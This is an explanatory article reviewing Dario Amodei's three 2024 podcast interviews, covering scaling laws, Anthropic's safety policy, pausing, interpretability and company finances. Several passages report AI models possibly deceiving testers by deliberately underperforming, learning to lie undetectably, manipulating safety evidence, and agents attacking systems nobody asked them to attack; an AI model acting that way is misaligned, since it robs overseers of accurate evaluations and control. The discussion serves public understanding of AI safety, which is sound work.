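# Dario Amodei's 2024 podcast interviews with Ezra Klein, Nicolai Tangen and Lex Fridman

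## The three interviews and the ideas they assume

Dario Amodei is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. In 2024 he gave three long podcast interviews: to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in April, to Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in June, and to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November. They discussed how fast AI is improving, what it might do for medicine and the economy, and how a company should behave if it expects its product to become dangerous. Much of what Amodei said assumes some background knowledge, mainly of Anthropic's safety policy and the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it.

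Amodei studied physics as an undergraduate and then computational neuroscience before moving into AI. He explained in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024) that he wanted to understand intelligence, but the AI of the mid-2000s did not excite him. In late 2014 he was at the Chinese search company Baidu, working on speech recognition with the researcher Andrew Ng. He then spent a year at Google and five at OpenAI, where he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He left around the end of 2020 with colleagues who had what he called their "own vision" of the work. Fortune (2023) reports that he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees.

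Klein's episode for The New York Times, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, went out to a general audience interested in politics. Tangen, who mostly interviews the heads of large companies, recorded his episode in Oslo, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. Fridman's interview is by far the longest and most technical of the three.

| Date (2024) | Host | Audience | Length | Anthropic's newest model |
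|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Ezra Klein | General, political | No figure in the show notes | Claude 3 |
| 26 June | Nicolai Tangen | Business, investors | 1 h 11 min | Claude 3 at recording, with a successor promised before broadcast |
| 11 November | Lex Fridman | Technology | About 2 h 40 min with Amodei, in an episode of more than 5 h | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The second half of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dario Amodei* consists of separate interviews with Amodei's colleagues Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Those interviews cover a different subject.

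The transcripts vary in quality. Fridman's show publishes its own human-made transcript. A blog reproduces the Times transcript of the Klein interview under the title *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. The Tangen transcript is machine-generated and has "Entropic" for Anthropic and "Chachapiti" for ChatGPT, so its gist is more reliable than its wording.

### Scaling laws

At Baidu, Amodei noticed that speech networks improved whenever he and his colleagues gave them more layers, more data and longer training. He suspected that this was peculiar to speech recognition. Then he saw the results of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, and decided that language was the right area in which to pursue the pattern, as he recalls in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

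At OpenAI he and his colleagues measured the pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Amodei is the last-named author and provided guidance. The quantity they tracked was the loss, a measure of prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. With plenty of data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss followed a simple curve:

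L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the computing power used for training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Still, an 11% cut in loss from 2.0 to 1.78 raises the probability a model typically assigns to the right token from 13.5% to about 17%.

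Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. This appeals to companies because it suggests that they can improve a model by spending more, without needing a new idea.

The scaling curve holds only while none of its inputs runs short. Amodei told Fridman that scaling is like a chemical reaction with three ingredients (network size, data and training time), which stops when one of them runs out. The recommended balance has changed since 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for a bigger model and little of it for more data. A later fit, known as Chinchilla, calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fit as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is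 the model's loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Scaling shrinks the last two terms but leaves E unchanged.

### Three things called "exponential"

The word "exponential" recurs in these interviews and refers to at least three quantities that behave differently: the compute used to train a model, the model's prediction error, and how useful the finished model is.

Compute has grown exponentially. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives the growth in compute for training leading models as 4.2 times a year between 2018 and May 2024. Amodei told Klein that GPT-1, from 2018, used something like 100,000 times less compute than the models of 2024, which works out at roughly sevenfold a year. That rate is higher, but it compares one early model with the newest ones, whereas the lower figure describes the leading models of each year. Klein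 illustrated exponential growth with a coronavirus outbreak that doubles every three days, going from one case to about a thousand in a month and a million in two; spending on compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, prediction error falls by only about 7% a year under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. Each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again, and Kaplan and colleagues write of diminishing returns. They also expected the curve to flatten eventually, because human text is partly unpredictable, and calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. That contradiction came from the slow growth in data that their recipe prescribed, and Chinchilla has since replaced that recipe. The published law therefore doesn't match Klein's introduction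 of the scaling laws, in which he said that "the relationship is exponential", or the show notes of The New York Times, which compared the curve to a hockey stick.

People care about useful ability, and neither Amodei nor his hosts had a formula for it. Amodei described a smooth exponential in what models can do but called the public's reaction "spiky", since models improved through 2021 and 2022 with little notice until ChatGPT came out. Researchers dispute whether ability itself rises smoothly. Some reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. According to van Duijn and colleagues, others replied that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that finer measures rise steadily.

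In practice, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Amodei gave Klein the example of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, whose work may take 20 or 30 steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 30-step task succeeds about one time in five. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 97% of the time. So a modest, smooth gain in per-step accuracy can make a useless agent useful.

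The later research is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. By contrast, research described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal abilities, even when those abilities were hard to foresee. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after the main run can substantially change a model's performance without changing the main run's compute. Lower loss does seem to bring more ability, but it is much harder to predict from the loss curve which abilities will appear and when. Kaplan and colleagues had warned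 in 2020 that smooth gains in loss might hide abrupt changes in capability.

Klein cautioned his listeners that the scaling laws are "not laws. They're observations", and that they draw on a few years of data, not hundreds. Amodei did not dispute this, and told Klein that his only evidence was that the predictions had held so far. Counting in years slightly understates the measurements, since the 2020 fit spans eight orders of magnitude in compute. But Amodei's forecasts depend on the scaling hypothesis, the conjecture that continued scaling will produce human-level ability or better across most cognitive tasks, and the 2020 fit is to loss, which cannot establish that hypothesis by itself. He argued for the hypothesis at greatest length in the Fridman interview.

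### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic tied its safety precautions to tests, since fixed dates would not work if AI kept becoming more capable and nobody could predict when a particular ability would arrive. It issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and that version was in force when Amodei spoke to Klein and Tangen. A revision took effect on 15 October 2024, four weeks before the Fridman episode.

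The policy addresses two risks. The first is catastrophic misuse, in which people use a model to cause mass harm, for instance with biological or cyber weapons. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that few people are both highly skilled and bent on atrocity, and that this small overlap has protected everyone else. He worried that a capable model could give the skill to people who have only the intent. The second is autonomy risk, in which a model acting on its own does harmful things that nobody intended.

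For both, the policy uses if-then commitments: if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, specified safeguards must be in place. Amodei defended this as a way to avoid crying wolf. He argued that the company would lose credibility if it heavily restricted models that are plainly harmless today, but that waiting for proof of harm would be too late. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a model triggered one before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

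The 2023 autonomy tests were computer tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden behaviour in another language model. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, and a model that passed half the tasks crossed the threshold. For biology, Amodei told Norges Bank Investment Management that outside biosecurity specialists checked whether a model could help a bad actor through a whole project over several weeks, which mattered more than whether it could correctly answer one alarming question. He said each new model had done better than the one before, but none had yet reached the level of serious concern.

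Anthropic arranged the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Amodei described the levels to Klein and, in more detail, to Fridman.

| Level | What marks it | Amodei's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too patchy to add much to a web search | The models of 2024 |
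| ASL-3 | Substantial help to attackers who are not states | A model that raises the risk of biological attack by something like 20% |
| ASL-4 | Large gains even for expert states, or a model that is the main source of the danger; on the autonomy side, some acceleration of AI research | North Korea, China or Russia gaining a military advantage |
| ASL-5 | Abilities beyond humanity's at these tasks | None |

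The highest biosafety level covers germs that already exist, but Anthropic was writing rules for systems nobody had built. It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3 precautions. Amodei thought a model could need those precautions as early as 2024. He described ASL-5 only roughly, in conversation.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision changed what the levels mean. An ASL had been both a class of model and a set of safeguards. The term now covers only the safeguards, though Amodei still called current models "ASL-2" in November. The revision also changed the test of autonomy from the ability to survive unaided on the internet and copy itself to the ability to do AI research. The earlier test had been a trigger for ASL-3 and became a checkpoint that prompts further testing. A model crosses the new threshold if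 it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it speeds up progress enough to fit two years' growth in effective compute, about a thousandfold, into one year.

In April Amodei told Klein that ASL-4 autonomy meant models close to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild", but in November he told Fridman that it meant accelerating AI research. A good argument for the new test is that a model that improves AI could produce new systems faster than anyone can check them.

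In other places, Amodei's spoken account differed slightly from the written policy. In November he named cyberattacks among the ASL-3 dangers, but in the written policy Anthropic set no threshold for them and promised only to keep assessing them. He had also told Klein that ASL-4 would probably cover persuasion, but Anthropic left it out in October, saying it was not yet well enough understood. The company has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was version 2.2.

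### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

AI companies commonly describe their goal as AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do whatever a human can. Amodei resisted the term in all three interviews. He told Klein that he had used it often ten years earlier, when researchers built narrow systems such as cat detectors and generality was worth arguing for, but that it was no longer useful now that models are general. He compared this to a traveller who says "we're going to Chicago" when the city is on the horizon, but asks about neighbourhoods and streets on arrival. With Tangen, he compared AI to a growing child, who doesn't become intelligent at any single moment. With Fridman, he compared it to computers in the 1990s, which kept getting faster but didn't turn into "supercomputers" on any particular day.

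Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In Fridman's summary, such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The objection is fair up to a point, but it assumes that ability grows smoothly, which is the least settled of the three "exponentials". It also fits poorly with the rest of what Amodei says. He defines powerful AI by a threshold, and he was willing to guess when it would be reached. The RSP, too, works only if Anthropic can identify a particular point on the curve where the rules change. Amodei partly conceded this to Klein when he allowed that some points on the curve may be "societally meaningful".

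## Ezra Klein, April 2024: safety levels, pausing and private power

Klein asked Amodei to guess how many years away the higher AI Safety Levels were. Amodei said that ASL-3, the level for models that substantially help non-state attackers, "could easily happen this year or next year". Klein replied, "Oh, Jesus Christ." Amodei said ASL-4 could come at any time from 2025 to 2028. Much of their conversation was about what companies or governments should do if dates like these were right.

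### How the forecasts turned out

Amodei's view changed little over the year. In June he told Tangen that no model had yet reached the level of serious concern. In November he told Lex Fridman that he wouldn't be surprised to reach ASL-3 in 2025, and would be very surprised if it took until 2030.

Amodei was right about ASL-3, although Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly come close to its danger thresholds, and that it often could not tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger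 models are out before they finish. Amodei had told Klein to expect "some more exact quantitative thing", but two years later Anthropic still had no test that could settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The ASL-4 forecast is harder to judge because Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4. On 31 March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3, it withdrew its promise to do so, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. By the time of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic used ASLs only to describe protections already in place. For future models, it had dropped fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and instead asked for a strong argument that the model is safe.

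The nearest surviving equivalent is a threshold for automated research, which Amodei was using as the mark of ASL-4 autonomy by November 2024. Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the output doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

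On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. So the autonomy half of ASL-4 arrived within Amodei's range if one accepts the substitute and counts expected capabilities as well as observed ones. There has been no comparable announcement about the other half, large gains for hostile states.

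### Pausing

Klein asked how anyone who believed in these dangers could expect the industry to slow down when each company and country has a reason to keep going. Amodei answered that a pause requires a coalition, and that general warnings aren't enough to build one. He said a military commander won't give up an advantage just because AI may be dangerous some day, but commanders and companies might hold back if someone showed them that a particular model helps people make biological weapons. Some would still object that adversaries will get the same ability, but at least everyone would see the trade-off. Amodei imagined such a demonstration taking place in 2025. If the danger turned out not to be real, development could continue.

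Amodei thought stopping development for a year in 2027 was "probably feasible", but stopping for ten years would be "really hard" because other countries would build the models, people would break the law and the economic pressure would be immense. Even a one-year pause would only give researchers more time, which they would have to use to understand the models.

The plan depended on a convincing demonstration, and there wasn't one in 2025. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 review that its thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks. Its case for asking others to act was weak because it was itself unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

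Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research.

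The July 2026 version still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The first situation will rarely arise, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as seldom more than a few months apart.

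Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. The complaint has merit, because Anthropic knew about the competition well before 2026. Amodei told Klein, while the original promise was in force, that other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. But the promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

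Later in 2026 Amodei began arguing for a slowdown anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, which is close to what he had hoped for in 2024, when he told Klein that he wanted the world to "learn bloodlessly". He also writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, meaning how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

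Anthropic has taken much smaller steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining, the main training run, of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

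Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its agreement with those figures is not independent confirmation.

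| Measure | Median delay, Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous abilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

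The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Likewise, during a waiting period researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low, and all of these medians come from wide ranges. But none of the measures comes near the year or two that Amodei says would matter. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might just have reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, though the delay gives Anthropic time for the security work it describes.

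In the November essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a year-long stop in 2027 would be feasible, although that remark assumed that a model had reached a danger threshold and nobody understood it. He still says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland disagrees with him mostly about how much time safety needs. Lifland expects it to take many years and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project's proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040, a longer delay than the ten-year stop that Amodei had told Klein would be so difficult.

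### Looking inside the models

A pause is useful only if researchers can use it to find out whether a model is safe. Amodei's main hope for this was interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. He told Klein that researchers had sometimes found neurons or statistical signals inside a model that reveal whether it is lying. He reasoned that a model learns from text that is partly true and partly false, so it helps the model to keep track of which is which. Developers might use such a signal to detect lies or to train the model further. The second use could undermine the first, because a model trained to suppress the signal might learn to lie without producing it.

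Klein wasn't reassured, saying the celebrated results gave only the vaguest idea of a few relationships inside toy models, which were far simpler than the products on sale. He said researchers could perhaps see a path to interpreting something with the mind of an inchworm, "and meanwhile, we're trying to create a superintelligence." Amodei replied that researchers were making real progress on models about six months old, but he shared the concern. He said Anthropic was putting as many resources into the work as it could while having to "keep up with the market". In June he told Tangen that researchers understood about 3% of how the models work. That figure is a guess, with no agreed way to measure it, but it tends to support Klein's point.

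By November Amodei had a more specific use in mind for interpretability. He told Fridman that a model at ASL-4 might be clever enough to deceive its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers would then need evidence from inside the model, which would be harder for it to corrupt than its answers. He also admitted that interpretability still had no commercial application after three or four years of work. A company under market pressure therefore has to fund it for other reasons.

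Interpretability has since become part of Anthropic's plans for checking Claude itself, so Klein's complaint about toy models is out of date. In version 3.4 Anthropic commits to making interpretability a meaningful part of its regular assessments of Claude's behaviour, though its safety case doesn't rest on interpretability alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their goals that affect everything they do. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how the current models were trained, and on an alignment assessment. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the July policy, Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, a deceptive model could have manipulated the evidence.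 Amodei raised this problem with Fridman, and interpretability can't yet remove it.

### Private power and the state

Amodei told Klein that he was uncomfortable with how much power he would have if his forecasts came true. The companies that controlled the AI models might then have far more power than social media companies do. He found it disturbing when people asked what he would do with AGI once he had built it, and said, "Who do you think you're talking to? Like a king?" He thought private control was fine for the time being, but that there was something undemocratic about it in the long run.

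Klein had heard the same from the heads of most AI companies, and compared it to the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet." Amazon had just invested $2.75 billion in Anthropic and would not want that investment nationalised. By the time the technology was too powerful for private hands, he said, there would be more money in it, and more customers and famous founders depending on it. He also pointed to the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. He was convinced the dispute was not about safety, but the board existed to press the off switch and had failed when it tried. He knew of no case in which a private industry had built something so powerful and then handed it over.

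Amodei granted that Klein was right to be sceptical, and said the question would become serious around ASL-4, one step short of models that raise "truly existential questions". Companies might then hand over the most dangerous components or abilities "without fully turning off the commercial tap", though he had no detailed plan for this. He doubted that governments would find it easy to build large models themselves, partly because of their hiring rules, but he wanted them to use and adapt existing models so that officials would learn the models' strengths and dangers. He cited the two world wars as a precedent for industry deferring to the state.

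Klein found the precedent alarming because in those cases, and in the coronavirus pandemic, companies and governments took unexpected steps only after a catastrophe, and "all those examples end up with millions of bodies". Amodei replied that he hoped for a convincing demonstration without a disaster.

Klein was right about the money. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nine days earlier, it had announced that it had met its research threshold, so it gained many new shareholders just as it reached the point Amodei had picked for considering the state's role. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally. He also doubts that it can move fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,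 he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Neither Klein nor Amodei discussed what would happen if the state wanted fewer restrictions than the company, as it did in 2026. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

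The dispute counts against Klein's view that the state needs a disaster before it will put heavy pressure on industry. It also complicates Amodei's position, because in 2024 he worried about private companies wielding this power and looked to government to steward it. Two years later, his own company was using its private position to restrain a government. Those restraints are defensible because surveillance and autonomous weapons can also concentrate power, and Amodei told Fridman that he worried more about the abuse of power than about AI's economic effects. But elected officials can fairly ask who gave Anthropic that role, and nothing he told Klein answers that question.

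### Persuasion

Most of the dangers Klein and Amodei discussed were still hypothetical, but Anthropic had measured persuasion, and Klein had read a draft of the paper. The researchers asked people their opinions on subjects that were debatable but not too heated, such as rules for colonising space. Each person then read a 250-word persuasive essay, written either by a hired human or by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, and the researchers measured how far opinions moved. Claude was almost as persuasive as the human writers, who were not necessarily experts.

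Claude did best when the researchers let it make things up, slightly outperforming the humans. Amodei's explanation was that people treat good grammar and clear thinking as rough signs of truth, because few humans can produce sophisticated falsehoods on demand. A model's false essay is as well written as its true one, so those signs are no longer reliable.

Klein, who called himself "on some level, a persuasion professional", thought the design had removed everything that would make AI persuasion new. A political campaign can't afford to have a person talk at length with every voter. An AI could do it, using each voter's search history, trying different characters and continuing as long as necessary. Amodei agreed completely. Anthropic tried to ban political persuasion on its own service, but it couldn't bind other companies or foreign governments. He hoped AI might also strengthen people's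 scepticism, but admitted he had no clear idea how.

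## Nicolai Tangen, June 2024: cost, competition and regulation

Nicolai Tangen asked Amodei what the models cost, who would make money from them, and what governments should do about them. When Amodei said that training runs costing $10 billion could start in 2025, Tangen objected that Anthropic didn't have that much money. Amodei agreed, saying it had raised only a little over $8 billion. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus.

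### What it costs to train a model

Amodei gave all three hosts a forecast of training costs. Checking it requires separating the costs of final training runs, experiments and clusters. The final training run produces the model that a company releases, but researchers carry out many experiments first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. A cluster, the set of linked chips on which a company trains its models, costs more than any single run because the chips last for years and can do other work.

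Estimates of a run's cost therefore count only the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up. On that basis, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Klein, April | Tangen, June | Fridman, November | Outside estimate for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use in 2024 | About $100 million | About $100 million | About $1 billion, including models in training | No figure |
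| Models in training in 2024 | Close to $1 billion | About $1 billion | As above | About $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs that year (Epoch AI) |
| 2025 | $5–10 billion in 2025–26 | $10 billion runs could start | A few billion | No figure |
| 2026 | As above | $10–100 billion at some point in 2025–27 | Perhaps above $10 billion | Hundreds of millions for the dearest run to July (Poleg) |
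| 2027 | No forecast | As above | $100 billion, for a cluster | Over $1 billion, on the trend to 2024 (Epoch AI) |

If these estimates are right, Amodei's figures for 2025 and 2026 were too high by roughly a factor of ten. The estimates are uncertain, since companies rarely publish their costs. His figures would be much more accurate if he had meant all the computing used to develop a model, but he told Klein he was multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, which sounds like the cost of a training run.

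In June, Amodei gave $100 billion as the possible price of a model, but in November he gave it as the price of a cluster that companies hoped to build by 2027. The later claim is easier to defend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That total doesn't give the price of any one cluster, but it does show that Amodei was right about the growth in spending, even though he overestimated how much would go into a single run.

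### Revenue and the risk of a bust

Tangen asked how much AI would raise productivity. Amodei said he was not an economist and talked about revenue instead. AI companies' revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so he could imagine it reaching hundreds of billions of dollars in two to three years and eventually trillions a year, more than any company has ever earned.

Anthropic's revenue has come close to that pace. Early in 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure must be an annualized rate at the end of the year, because the company took in only about $2.6 billion in the first nine months. The earlier two figures are probably annualized rates as well.

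| Year | Annual rate at the end of the period | Revenue actually reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $100 million | No figure |
| 2024 | About $1 billion | No figure |
| 2025 | $9–10 billion | $1.2 billion in the first half, $1.4 billion in the third quarter |
| 2026 | About $81 billion, on 31 October | $16.3 billion in the first half, $17.0 billion in the third quarter |

Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic calculates its annual rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times the monthly subscription fees. One good month can therefore raise the figure a lot. Reported revenue is the safer guide. It more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew more slowly in the third, by 47%.

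Amodei's forecast of "hundreds of billions" runs until June 2027. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter pace, it alone would be earning at a rate of more than $200 billion a year by then, though it warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply. The forecast was for AI companies in general, so it has a good chance of coming true, but trillions are still a long way off.

Tangen also asked why Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was worth $3 trillion. Amodei said investors were anticipating demand. Companies like his were paying for huge clusters because they expected the models to earn a great deal, but the revenue hadn't arrived yet. He said it could all turn out to be "a bust" if the models stopped improving, and that he was betting against that but nobody knew.

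The revenue has since arrived, and the main danger now is that Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. The Straits Times reports that $70 billion of its $895 billion in commitments falls due before September 2027. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as it paid more for short-term computing capacity. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is mostly an accounting charge. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers account for about a quarter of revenue, and that the company attributes 5–7% of this year's revenue to customers it later found breaking its rules.

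Some of the demand is also circular. Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which then spends some of the money on their cloud services. Amodei described a similar loop in 2024 when he told Tangen that his keenest customers were often Silicon Valley companies that sold to other Silicon Valley companies. He was worried about who would benefit from AI, but an investor would also worry about what happens if one company in the loop cuts its spending.

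### The race to the top

Competition can push companies to cut corners on safety. Amodei told Tangen and Fridman that a company could also start a "race to the top" by adopting a good practice and showing that it can still compete. Its rivals copy the practice, either because they admire it or because their employees and the public press them to. The first company then loses its advantage and has to find something new to do. Once most of the industry has adopted the practice, lawmakers can impose it on the rest. He said this didn't require Anthropic to be the good guy, because the aim was to change everyone's incentives.

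His main example was interpretability. One of Anthropic's first teams worked on it under Chris Olah, and the research attracted job candidates. Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he said those companies soon had interpretability teams too. His other example was the Responsible Scaling Policy. He had heard that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were considering similar policies, as OpenAI and Google had earlier.

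Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research for about two years, explained his departure in the same way. He told Fridman that his concern was how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, so that safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting." He denied that he and his colleagues had left over the company's deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling products; he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He thought it was useless to argue with a boss who had a different vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and run "a clean experiment", which others could copy or ignore. He didn't say which decisions at OpenAI he had objected to.

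It is hard to know how much of the copying Anthropic caused. Olah had led interpretability research at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Anthropic issued its safety policy before OpenAI did, but in between, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish such policies ahead of its November 2023 summit. Anthropic's example probably helped, especially since its policy gave rivals a model to adapt.

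Rivals have been less willing to copy practices that could weaken their competitive position. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause. When Anthropic gave qualified support to a California safety bill in 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. A race to the top seems to work much better for practices that are cheap or attract staff than for those that would slow a company down.

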